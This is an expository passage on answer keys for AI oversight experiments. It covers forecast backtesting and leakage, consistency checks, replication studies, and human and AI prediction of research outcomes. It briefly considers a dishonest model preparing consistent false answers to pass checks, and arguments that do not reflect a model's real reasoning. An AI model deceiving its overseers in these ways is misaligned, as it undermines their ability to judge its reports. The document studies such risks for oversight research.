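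Deliberation between models has had mixed results. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) observes that deliberation has helped human forecasting teams and improved models' performance in mathematics and logic. In forecasting, according to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, it improves accuracy in groups of different models but not among copies of one model. Giving each forecaster different evidence also helps. A debate between two copies of the same model with the same news articles may therefore give a judge little useful information.

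None of these experiments tested whether a judge can resist a misleading forecaster. An experimenter could test this with the agent score difference, by having an adviser argue for each outcome in turn and scoring the judge once the question resolves. This measure is noisier for forecasts than for arithmetic, because the better case may have been for the outcome that didn't happen. If an event with a 30 percent chance happens, a judge who thought it wouldn't will lose points for a sensible verdict. The test therefore needs many questions to average out this noise.

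### Resolved forecasts as an answer key

| Property | How well resolved forecasts meet it |
|---|---|
| Exactness | High for most outcomes, apart from disputed resolutions. But an outcome is only weak evidence about whether a probability was right. |
| Coverage | Limited to events with a deadline and a public source. Questions about the distant future are of little practical use. |
| Speed | Poor. ForecastBench waits 50 days before ranking a new system, and many questions take longer to resolve. |
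| Low cost | Programs can write and resolve questions based on public data cheaply. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000. |
| Fresh supply | Excellent. New events keep happening, and ForecastBench adds 500 questions every two weeks. |
| Difficulty scale | Approximate. Experimenters can use the accuracy of market forecasts or the time to the deadline. In a 2015 study, superforecasters did as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. |
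| Step-level truth | None. A forecaster can be right for bad reasons, and the outcome does not reveal which step was wrong. |
| Independence | Strong, unless the forecast affects the event. A widely believed prediction that a bank will fail may cause a run on it. |
| Fidelity | Outcomes are real events that people care about. But the wording may miss the point, and decision-makers often want to know what would happen if they acted differently. |

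The last problem is that only one course of events takes place. A conditional question, such as whether the stock market will fall if a certain party wins, cannot be scored if the party loses. If the party wins and the market falls, something else, such as a recession already under way, may have caused both. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

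The institute is turning to Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which players build civilizations, to study causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved position and play on from it many times, with and without a change to one decision. The share of games in which an event happens estimates the event's probability in each case. Forecasters could then be scored against these estimates instead of a single outcome, but only on events in a game.

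## Judging forecasts before the outcome is known

An experimenter who cannot wait for questions to resolve has two alternatives. One is backtesting, which means asking about past events as if they were still to come. The other is checking a forecaster's answers against one another for contradictions. These consistency checks work even for questions about 2040, but they can only show that something is wrong, not what the right answer is.

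### Three kinds of leakage

To run a backtest, the experimenter picks a past date, limits the forecaster to information from before that date, and asks about events between then and now. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how later information still reaches the forecaster.

Training leakage occurs when a model's training data includes information about the outcome. Developers publish a training cutoff for most models, but it is approximate. When researchers tested a version of GPT-4o, it gave its cutoff as October 2023 and responded that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November, for a meeting that became public only on 8 November. The researchers caution that newspapers had discussed a possible visit in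 October, so the answer may have been a guess. A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff, because the training data cannot include anything later.

Search leakage occurs when a forecaster's search tools reveal information from after the cutoff date. The researchers searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organization that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January to September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but mentioned the prize, probably because someone had updated the page. The ranking of results can also leak later information. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned pages about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

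Logical leakage occurs when a forecaster can deduce the answer to a question from the fact that the experimenter can already score the question. For example, a question written in 2021 might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the test is taking place in 2025 can rule out "yes". In one well-known dataset, at least 3.8 percent of the questions had resolved early in this way, and in another at least 10 percent were trivial for the same reason. Experimenters can prevent this by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

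Questions written after the event can also reveal their answers, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could use such clues to answer over 80 percent of one set of news-based yes-or-no questions correctly. One question in that set was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

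Search leakage can make a model look much better at forecasting. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), a model that received only leak-free documents had a Brier score of 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. It scored 0.108 with documents that clearly revealed the outcome, all from a date-limited Google search. *ForecastGym* (2026) reports leaks through the date filters of all three search services tested. Exa removed results with dates that were too recent but let through undated ones, which made up 61 percent of the total. Gemini scored 0.080 with Exa's filtered results, far better than even the prediction market did on live evidence.

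### Archives that stop at the forecast date

Experimenters can avoid most search leakage by replacing the live web with a frozen archive. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) does this for 287 questions, all asked as of 1 July 2026. Its archive contains about 20.1 million news pages that a web crawler saved before that date, so later edits cannot appear in them. For background, it also includes the last version of each relevant Wikipedia article from before the date.

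The archive's search tool ranks pages by how well their words match the query, using word statistics from the archive alone, so it doesn't favour pages that later events made prominent, as a live search engine would. *FutureSim* (2026) describes another archive of saved news, whose search tool uses a language model to match meanings as well as words. That model finished training in mid-2025, before the events in the questions, so it could not have learned which articles would turn out to matter.

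An archive contains only what someone saved, so some researchers screen live web pages instead. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a filter for search-result summaries and full pages. According to Wang and colleagues, this filter is given the question and its answer, which can lead it to withhold legitimate evidence. It withheld a forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the outcome. Wang and colleagues' own screening model is given neither and checks only whether the text was public in time. It withheld 16 percent of some 300,000 pages.

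Wang and colleagues tested eight models without search, with the archive alone, with screened web pages alone, and with both sources. Having both sources improved every model's score. The archive alone produced about four fifths of the average gain, so most of the benefit of searching came from evidence that was available on 1 July. Without search, the best model scored only slightly better than always forecasting 50 percent, so the models did not appear to have memorized the outcomes. The questions are less secure than the archive, because the people or programs that wrote some of them could see the outcomes.

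Backtesting shortens the wait for outcomes but does not remove it, because no past events are safely beyond the training data of a model released last week. Once enough events from after the training period have resolved, an experimenter can run every oversight protocol on them in a single day. The questions can also cover several forecast dates, which reduces the chance that one election or war decides many of the outcomes.

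### Measuring how much a leak has raised a score

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that the usual test for training leakage, comparing a model's accuracy before and after its cutoff, is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, which an auditor would normally take as a sign of leakage.

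A model legitimately knows more about the world near its cutoff than about the world a year later, so its forecasts get worse with time even if it has seen no outcomes. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate this recency effect from leakage, however many questions the experimenter adds. The experimenter needs a reference from outside the backtest, and Zhang and Stadie propose two.

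The first is the exact cutoff. The value of recent knowledge should fade gradually, whereas memorized outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden rise in error at that date indicates a leak. The second is a clean control, a model that cannot have seen the outcomes but whose accuracy fades with time in the same way. If $m$ is the Brier score of the model under test and $c$ is that of the control, the leak has improved the model's score on the earlier questions by

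$$B = (m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{before}}) - (c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}).$$

Suppose the model scores 0.14 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.19 on later ones, while the control scores 0.17 and 0.19. The model's error rose by 0.05 and the control's by 0.02, so $B$ is 0.03. Adding this to 0.14 gives a leakage-adjusted score of 0.17. The result depends on the choice of control. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leak in one model when they used a carefully matched control, but the estimate rose to 0.055 when they replaced that control with the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo.

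Even a vague memory of the outcome can improve a model's score. Suppose that, without any memory of the outcome, a model would have given a 40 percent chance to an event that happened, for a squared error of 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70 percent, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

Zhang and Stadie tested their methods by planting a leak. They trained two copies of a model on the same documents, except that only one copy's documents stated how events had turned out. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 per question improved it by 0.063. The cutoff method detected the leak in the right copy but estimated its effect at 0.052, about twice the true average of 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model had learned to lean towards "no", which harmed its later forecasts and widened the gap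 between its scores before and after the cutoff. A jump at the cutoff is therefore good evidence of a leak, but its size is not a reliable guide to how much to correct a score.

Among current models, only GPT-5.5 showed a significant jump, of 0.078 points at its December 2025 cutoff. That estimate is based on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. A second comparison, with models from other companies, gave a smaller, non-significant jump of 0.034 points. The smallest leaks that the other tests could reliably have detected were roughly 0.05 to 0.11 points. A smaller leak could still exceed the gap between superforecasters and the best AI systems on ForecastBench, and so reverse their ranking.

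### Answers that cannot all be right

A consistency check needs no outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives 60 percent to event A, 30 percent to event B and 95 percent to "A or B". The laws of probability require that

$$\max(\Pr(A), \Pr(B)) \le \Pr(A \text{ or } B) \le \min(1, \Pr(A) + \Pr(B)).$$

The third forecast must therefore lie between 60 and 90 percent. It would be 90 only if A and B could not both happen. At least one of the three forecasts is wrong, but the check does not show which. The forecast for "A or B" may be too high, or the forecast for A alone or B alone may be too low.

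Someone could make money from this mistake by betting at the forecaster's odds. They buy a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if A happens and another for 30 cents that pays a dollar if B happens. They also sell, for 95 cents, a promise to pay a dollar if either happens. If neither event happens, they keep the 5-cent difference. If one happens, the winning ticket covers the promise and they still keep the 5 cents. If both happen, they gain a further dollar. A set of bets that makes money whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and the guaranteed profit measures how inconsistent the forecasts are.

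Fluri and colleagues put such checks into a general form. Let $f$ be the model and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ a set of questions. A check consists of a relation $P$ between the questions and a relation $Q$ that the true answers must satisfy whenever $P$ holds. The model passes if

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \implies Q(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)).$$

In the example, $P$ is the fact that the third question asks whether at least one of the first two events will happen, and $Q$ is the inequality above. A person has to understand only $P$ and $Q$ and doesn't need to be able to answer any of the questions, so the method can find errors in models that are better than any human expert.

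The researchers also tested a superhuman system, the chess engine Leela. Besides rotating and mirroring the board, they took positions with only one legal move and played it, which cannot change who is winning. Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 6.3 percent of these cases. They also compared Leela's evaluations before and after the moves it recommended. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, which allowed a mating attack, it rated Black's chance at 0. Such large errors were rare, but a deliberate search found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

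They then tested two language models, now long out of date, on forecasting questions. The table gives the share of cases with an inconsistency above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | What it requires | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event will and will not happen add up to 100 percent. | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording a question does not change the forecast. | 30.8% | 12.5% |
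| Monotonicity | Forecasts of the 100-metre world record never get slower in later years. | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | $\Pr(A \mid B)\Pr(B) = \Pr(B \mid A)\Pr(A)$ | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on the simple checks but hardly better on Bayes' rule, so harder checks may remain useful as models improve.

We may never learn whether a legal decision was correct. If a judge refuses bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have committed another crime while free. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with versions in which the record was clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5 percent), the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. At least one decision in each of those pairs must be wrong, whatever the right bail policy is.

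### Does consistency predict accuracy?

A forecaster can be perfectly consistent and badly wrong. One that gives 5 percent to A, 5 percent to B and 10 percent to "A or B" passes a consistency check even if A is almost certain to happen. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent. No one can construct a Dutch book against that forecaster. A model that had memorized every outcome would also be perfectly consistent, so consistency checks cannot detect leakage in a backtest.

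Among existing models, though, the more consistent ones tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for probabilities of various daily stock returns. Ranking the models by guaranteed betting profit gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a correlation of 0.91. The consistency measure also separated the models more clearly, since the profits varied by a factor of about 100 while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. But irrelevant details in the prompt could make forecasts ten times less consistent, so a comparison is fair only if every model gets the same wording.

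The evidence from a wider range of questions is weaker. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten checks to forecasts whose outcomes they could look up. Inconsistency averaged over all ten checks correlated with the Brier score at between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. Checks on conditional probabilities had the highest correlations, up to 0.92. For the "A or B" check, the correlation ranged from −0.31 to 0.24, so it was almost no help in predicting accuracy. Some of the overall correlation arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with the same Brier scores, at 0.38 and 0.55.

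These figures compare forecasters' overall performance. They may help an experimenter choose between two models, but they don't show whether a judge should believe a particular forecast.

Consistency and accuracy can also stop being correlated when someone tries to make a forecaster more consistent. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions of a chosen kind. The forecasts became more consistent on that check, but not reliably more consistent on others or more accurate. A forecaster can pass several of the checks by always answering 50 percent. Training on real outcomes does not make a forecaster fully consistent either. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), it reduced violations of the rule for "A and B" by 75 percent but made consistency on negation worse.

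Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, show that making forecasts consistent can improve or worsen their accuracy, depending on the method. They generated related questions for each ForecastBench question and had a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 answer them all separately. A language model without special training then revised the answers until they were perfectly consistent, which made the Brier score 4 percent worse. A model trained for the task, which also read the reasoning behind each forecast, improved the score by 9.3 percent and removed 82 to 90 percent of the inconsistency. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7 percent. Contradictions seem most useful as a reason to re-examine the evidence, which a judge in an oversight experiment could also do.

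No one has shown that consistency predicts accuracy in long-range forecasts, where experimenters would need it most. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which should provide some evidence. Fluri and colleagues suggest that true answers may be easier to keep consistent than false ones, but a capable, dishonest model that can predict the checks could prepare consistent false answers.

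### When either method can replace waiting

A backtest can stand in for waiting if it meets all of these conditions:

- The forecast date falls after the release of every model in the experiment, including the judge.
- All searches use copies of pages saved before that date.
- The experimenter chose the questions from information available at the time, and could by now have confirmed any of the possible answers.
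- No human judge remembers the outcome.
- The difference between the protocols is larger than any leak that the experimenter's tests could have missed.

If a backtest fails one of these conditions, it can still help an experimenter decide which protocols deserve a live test.

A consistency check can prove, before any outcome is known, that at least one forecast in a set is wrong, but passing the check is no reason to label a forecast correct. An experimenter can also use consistency to rank forecasters if it has already predicted accuracy on resolved questions of the same kind, and if nobody has trained or adjusted the forecasters to pass the checks. For questions that resolve decades from now, that ranking assumes that consistency also predicts accuracy over longer periods, which has not been tested.

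## Findings later replicated or refuted

Scientists can test a published claim whenever they can afford to run another study, while forecasters usually have to wait for events. In an oversight experiment based on replication, the judge reads a paper and predicts whether one of its claims, such as a link between sleep and exam marks, will replicate. Models may argue for either answer. The experimenter then scores the judge against the result of a new study.

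The SCORE programme (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) is a major source of findings later replicated or refuted. With funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency, its 865 researchers examined social and behavioural science papers published from 2009 to 2018. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarizes their results.

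### Three ways to check a result

SCORE distinguished three kinds of check. Suppose a survey of 1,000 students finds that those who sleep longer get better marks. In a reproduction, someone repeats the original analysis on the original data and should get the same numbers. In a robustness check, other analysts analyze the same data but make different reasonable choices, such as leaving out students with jobs. In a replication, researchers ask the same question using new data, here from different students.

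| Check | Data | Analysis | Result in SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Original | Original | 74% of 143 papers reproduced at least approximately, and 54% precisely. |
| Robustness | Original | At least five analysts per paper, each with their own method | 74% of reanalyses led to the original conclusion, but only 34% gave nearly the same effect size. |
| Replication | New | A new test of the same question | 49% of 164 papers replicated. |

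A failed reproduction may mean only that the authors shared too little data or code. Researchers assessed 600 papers and found that only 24 percent had data available. When authors had shared both data and code, 91 percent of papers reproduced at least approximately, compared with 38 percent when the researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

Experimenters need replications to learn whether a finding holds beyond the original data. Reproduction also cannot replace replication because code with an error gives the same wrong number every time someone runs it. According to the Center for Open Science, SCORE's measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another.

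### About half the claims replicated

In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. The replication teams used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed each plan in advance. Most replications were large, and the median one had a 99.6 percent chance of detecting the original effect if its reported size was right.

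The main criterion for success was a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. By that standard, 151 of the 274 claims replicated (55.1 percent). Some papers contributed several claims, and the rate falls to 49.3 percent when each paper counts only once. Another 24 claims had significant results in the opposite direction. *What is replication?* reports a similar rate for six earlier projects, in which 90 of 190 claims (47 percent) replicated.

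A replication rate near one half suits an oversight experiment because a judge who always gives the same verdict is right only about half the time. But the sample leans towards studies that are practical to repeat. Of 1,500 eligible papers, teams started work on 198 and finished 164. Tyner and colleagues also left out qualitative research and claims that something has no effect.

### How the criterion changes the label

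Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria for a successful replication, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 percent depending on the criterion. The range was also wide in earlier projects. *Evaluating meta-analysis as a replication success measure* reports 36 to 68 percent for psychology and 61 to 78 percent for economics.

An invented claim with typical SCORE numbers shows why. The original study finds a correlation of 0.25 in 206 participants, and the replication finds one of 0.10 in 545. The table applies four of the criteria to the replication result and to a slightly weaker one of 0.08.

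| Criterion for success | Replication finds 0.10 | Replication finds 0.08 | SCORE papers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two studies combined show a significant effect. | Pass | Pass | 74.8% |
| The replication's result falls in the range that the original predicts, allowing for chance in both studies (0.09 to 0.39). | Pass | Fail | 51.2% |
| The replication is significant in the same direction. | Pass | Fail | 49.3% |
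| The original result falls in the replication's own 95 percent confidence interval (0.02 to 0.18 for the first result). | Fail | Fail | 28.6% |

The criterion that combines the studies tests whether there is any effect, but it counts the original evidence again, which came from a study chosen because its result was positive. The last criterion tests whether the effect is as large as the original study reported. A claim can fail it even if the effect is real, and the invented claim fails it if the true correlation is 0.10.

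van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, calculated how often several of these criteria give the right answer with samples like SCORE's. They conclude that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to decide. If the true correlation is 0.1 in both studies, for example, the tests of whether the two studies agree needed a replication with more than 2,000 participants to be reliable, while the median in their data was 556. They advise against the confidence-interval criterion altogether. Because replications are usually larger than the originals, their intervals are narrow and often miss the original estimate even when both studies measure the same effect.

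An experimenter can avoid arguments over what counts as a replication by stating a criterion in the question. For example, the experimenter might ask the judge whether a new study of 545 people will find a significant correlation in the same direction as the original. The label is then correct by definition, just as a Lean label is correct if the judge's prose matches the formal statement.

A verdict on whether a finding will replicate is a forecast of a result that depends partly on chance. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of 545 people will find a significant correlation about 65 percent of the time. Even a judge who knew the true correlation would be wrong on about a third of such claims. The experimenter should ask the judge for a probability, as with other forecasts, and use the largest replications available.

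### A failed replication does not refute the claim

A replication can miss a real effect by chance, because the team made a mistake, or because it differs from the original in a way that matters. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on what the original claim was about, and the team may guess wrong.

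Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, calculate how much one failure should change our minds. They begin with the chance that a finding will replicate in a new study of the same size, given its p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect. Let $z$ be the true effect and $c$ the original estimate, both in standard errors, and let $\pi(z)$ describe how common each true effect is in the field. The chance of replication is

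$$r(p) = \frac{\int \left[1-\Phi(1.96-z)\right]\varphi(c-z)\,\pi(z)\,dz}{\int \varphi(c-z)\,\pi(z)\,dz},$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve of the normal distribution and $\Phi$ is the area under it up to a given point. The term in square brackets is the chance that the new study is significant if the true effect is $z$. The rest of the formula averages that chance over all the true effects that could have produced the original estimate, giving more weight to the likelier ones.

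A p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, corresponds to $c = 1.96$. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, the new study would be equally likely to land above or below the threshold, so the chance of replication would be 50 percent. In experimental economics, Vu and Faridani estimate that the chance is only 25 percent, because most findings that just reach the threshold got there partly by luck. Their estimate rises to 40 percent at a p-value of 0.01 and reaches 80 percent only for p-values below 0.00006.

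A failed replication of a finding at the threshold is only weak evidence against it, because failure is the expected result. The probability that the true effect is close to zero is 0.16 before the replication, 0.21 after a failure and 0.02 after a success. An experimenter who labelled the claim "false" after one such failure would therefore probably be wrong. Most SCORE replications had larger samples than the originals, so their failures are stronger evidence.

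A successful replication also doesn't show that the original explanation was right. Suppose a study finds that children with more books at home read better and concludes that the books are the cause. Parents who buy books may also read to their children more, and a second survey that fails to account for this may find the same pattern. The judge could correctly reject the explanation and still lose points when the pattern replicates. To prevent this, the question should cover only the pattern.

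### How well people and machines predict replications

SCORE also tested whether people could predict the outcomes. In the repliCATS project, groups held a structured discussion of each claim before giving their estimates. In Replication Markets, people traded on the outcomes. According to the Center for Open Science, predictions were right 76 percent of the time in repliCATS and 78 percent in Replication Markets. These figures come from each project's best-performing measure, so they may somewhat overstate the forecasters' accuracy.

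Three teams built automatic systems to predict which claims would replicate. The systems were MACROSCORE, A+ and Synthetic Markets, which used trading bots. None predicted replication consistently, although some earlier studies of machine prediction had been encouraging.

The p-value alone can be a strong guide to whether a finding will replicate. Vu and Faridani's formula, which uses only the p-value, predicted the outcomes of earlier replication projects in economics, psychology and social science with a lower average squared error than prediction markets. An oversight experiment should therefore report how well the formula does on the same claims the judge assesses. If the judge does no better, the models' arguments may have added nothing to the p-value printed in the paper.

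In 2025, the Center for Open Science started the Predicting Replicability Challenge, a public competition to see whether automatic methods could improve. Teams received the results of earlier replications to train on and then gave each new claim a probability of replicating. The table compares the Brier score of each team's best model with 0.25, the score for always answering 50 percent.

| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Share that replicated, lowest-rated fifth of claims | Share that replicated, highest-rated fifth |
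|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 0 | About the same as the highest-rated | 4 points more than the lowest-rated |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 15 | 33% | 78% |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 8 | 29% | 61% |

In the second round, the models clearly distinguished stronger claims from weaker ones. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, reports that median accuracy rose from 51 percent in the first round to 63 percent in the second. The best models matched or beat earlier attempts to predict whether the same claims would replicate, depending on which attempts are compared.

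The models did worse in the third round, mostly because they were overconfident about the claims they rated highest. The Center for Open Science suggests several reasons. The claims came from a different project, on health behaviour, and only 46 percent of them replicated, compared with 52 and 55 percent in the earlier rounds. Teams that knew the earlier rates may have set their probabilities too high. With only 41 claims, chance may also have contributed. The organizers have promised a fuller analysis, including a comparison with the SCORE systems.

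These results do not show that any model predicts replications better than the best human groups, but an oversight experiment only needs a model that predicts them better than the judge does.

Contamination is harder to avoid now that SCORE has published its data, since later models may have trained on the outcomes. Human judges can also know the answers. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* dropped ten claims because media coverage might have revealed the results to participants.

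### Markets with human and AI traders

In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by running their experiment in April 2023, when the outcomes of their 30 test claims were still unpublished. The claims came from SCORE, five from each of six fields. Researchers in each field traded contracts that paid one dollar if a claim replicated, so a final price of $0.70 represented a 70 percent chance of replication.

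In the hybrid markets, researchers traded alongside simple AI agents. Each agent represented one of 402 earlier replications and bought contracts when the new paper resembled the one replicated earlier in features such as its statistics and journal. Training kept the agents that made money and added slightly altered copies of them. The researchers could read the full paper.

Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the hybrid markets mostly matched or beat markets with agents alone, but the hybrid markets were right about 16 of the 30 individual claims and the agent-only markets about 17. Final prices in the agent-only markets were all between 0.61 and 0.76, so those markets predicted that every claim would replicate.

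The hybrid markets had a slightly lower average error than the agents alone, where error is the distance between the final price and the outcome (0 or 1). Averaged over the six fields, the error was 0.454 for the hybrid markets and 0.470 for the agents, while always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.5. Markets with only human traders also covered 15 of the claims. Judging by their final prices, these markets were right on 9 claims, while the agents were right on 8 and the hybrid markets on 7. Fifteen claims are too few to rank the three methods.

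The agents were much simpler than current language models and gave no reasons for their trades. The human traders could therefore respond only to the price, whereas a judge in a debate can examine an argument.

### Assistants that miss errors

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help people check research. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Human-only teams could not use AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the paper, data or code themselves.

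Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published paper, find coding errors and propose robustness checks. The organizers had already reproduced the results, so they knew it was possible. Each event also included two papers with errors that the organizers had found earlier and kept secret. An error counted as major if it could affect the paper's claims.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
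|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The assisted teams reproduced the results about as often as the human-only teams but found fewer than half as many major errors (p = 0.006). The difference in minor errors was not significant. This matters for oversight because an assistant can make its users less likely to notice serious mistakes without changing the final answer. An experimenter who recorded only whether each team reproduced the results would have missed this effect.

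The events took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and today's agents are far better at running code and searching files. Brodeur and colleagues describe the AI-led result as a lower bound. The result for assisted teams may also have changed, in either direction, because a better assistant could find more errors itself but could also make people check less carefully.

This design is useful for testing oversight because undisclosed coding errors provide an answer key for particular steps of an analysis, which replications do not. An experimenter could have one model defend the analysis and another criticize it, then see whether the judge identifies the known error. The list of known errors may be incomplete, so someone would have to check any new ones the judge reports.

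### Predictions made before anyone sees the result

An experimenter can choose a study that nobody has run, seal the predictions and then run it, instead of looking for old claims. As with a forecast, the result cannot leak. The experimenter can also choose a sample large enough to make the result informative, and repeat the study if the first result is unclear.

Experiments on AI models are particularly suitable because they run on computers and don't require recruiting participants. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, half meant to improve a program's score and half to worsen it. Each model implemented its own changes, and the researchers measured the results. They then gave five models the code and the proposed change, and asked each to predict the new score.

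Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82 percent of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results ($R^2 = 0.49$). All five models underestimated large changes, whereas Bansal and colleagues cite research in which models overestimated effects in social science experiments. A judge who applied the correction for one field to the other would make the predictions worse.

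The models predicted results that already existed but were hidden from them. The labels seem fairly stable, since two models got nearly the same results for 58 of the 66 ideas they both implemented. The models also showed no sign of favouring their own ideas, which matters if an experimenter wants a model to judge proposals from a copy of itself.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of a model exceeding human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. On 45 pairs of ideas about language models, the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9 percent of the time, no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on past results, and that could search older papers, was right 64.4 percent of the time, a difference of only seven pairs.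 The system also scored 77 percent on a test set of 1,585 pairs and 63.6 percent on 35 unpublished ideas.

This system would be hard to oversee by debate because the researchers trained it to give only the answer. When they trained the model to write out its reasoning first, it was right just 48 percent of the time. If an expert asked the more accurate version for an argument, that argument might have little to do with how it reached its prediction. The expert would have to decide how far to trust it from its past record.

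In the natural sciences, the models tested so far have not clearly outperformed experts at predicting experimental results. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models answered between 14 and 26 percent correctly, and human experts about 20 percent. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

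The experts were much better than the models at recognizing which results they could predict. They were right about 5 percent of the time on questions they rated least predictable without running the experiment, and about 80 percent of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20 percent of the time whatever rating they gave, so a judge could not use these models' stated confidence to pick out their good predictions. The experts' ratings could help a judge decide when to rely on human knowledge.

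### Replications as an answer key

| Property | How well replications meet it |
|---|---|
| Exactness | Weak for the truth of a claim. The label depends on the criterion and on chance. High if the question is only what the new study will find. |
| Coverage | Limited to claims that someone can afford to test on new data. Most of the evidence comes from social science, though Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, repeated 50 experiments from 23 papers. |
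| Speed | Poor. SCORE began in 2019 and reported its main results in 2026. Machine-learning experiments and reproductions are faster. |
| Low cost | Poor for new studies. Even questions about published results can be expensive: Sehwag and colleagues spent $336,000 on 405 of them. |
| Fresh supply | Small. Replication projects have produced hundreds of outcomes, not thousands, and published ones may enter training data. New machine-learning experiments are easier to produce. |
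| Difficulty scale | Approximate. The original p-value gives a rough chance of replication, and claims with a chance near 50 percent are the hardest to call. |
| Step-level truth | None from a replication, which does not locate the flaw in a paper. Known coding errors provide it for some analyses. |
| Independence | Strong, because new data decide the outcome. Weaker if the judged model helps to design or analyse the new study. |
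| Fidelity | Partial. People want to know whether a claim is true and why, but a replication tests only whether a similar study gives a similar result. |

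## Allowing for wrong labels and small samples

Wrong labels usually make two oversight protocols look more alike than they are. Suppose a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts with true accuracy $a$, and a share $e$ of the labels is wrong at random. The judge scores a point by being right where the label is right, with probability $a(1-e)$, or by being wrong where the label is wrong, with probability $(1-a)e$. The expected score is

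$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e).$$

The measured gap between any two protocols is therefore the true gap multiplied by $1-2e$. If 20 percent of the labels are wrong, protocols with true accuracies of 60 and 70 percent score 56 and 62 percent, so a 10-point gap shrinks to 6 points.

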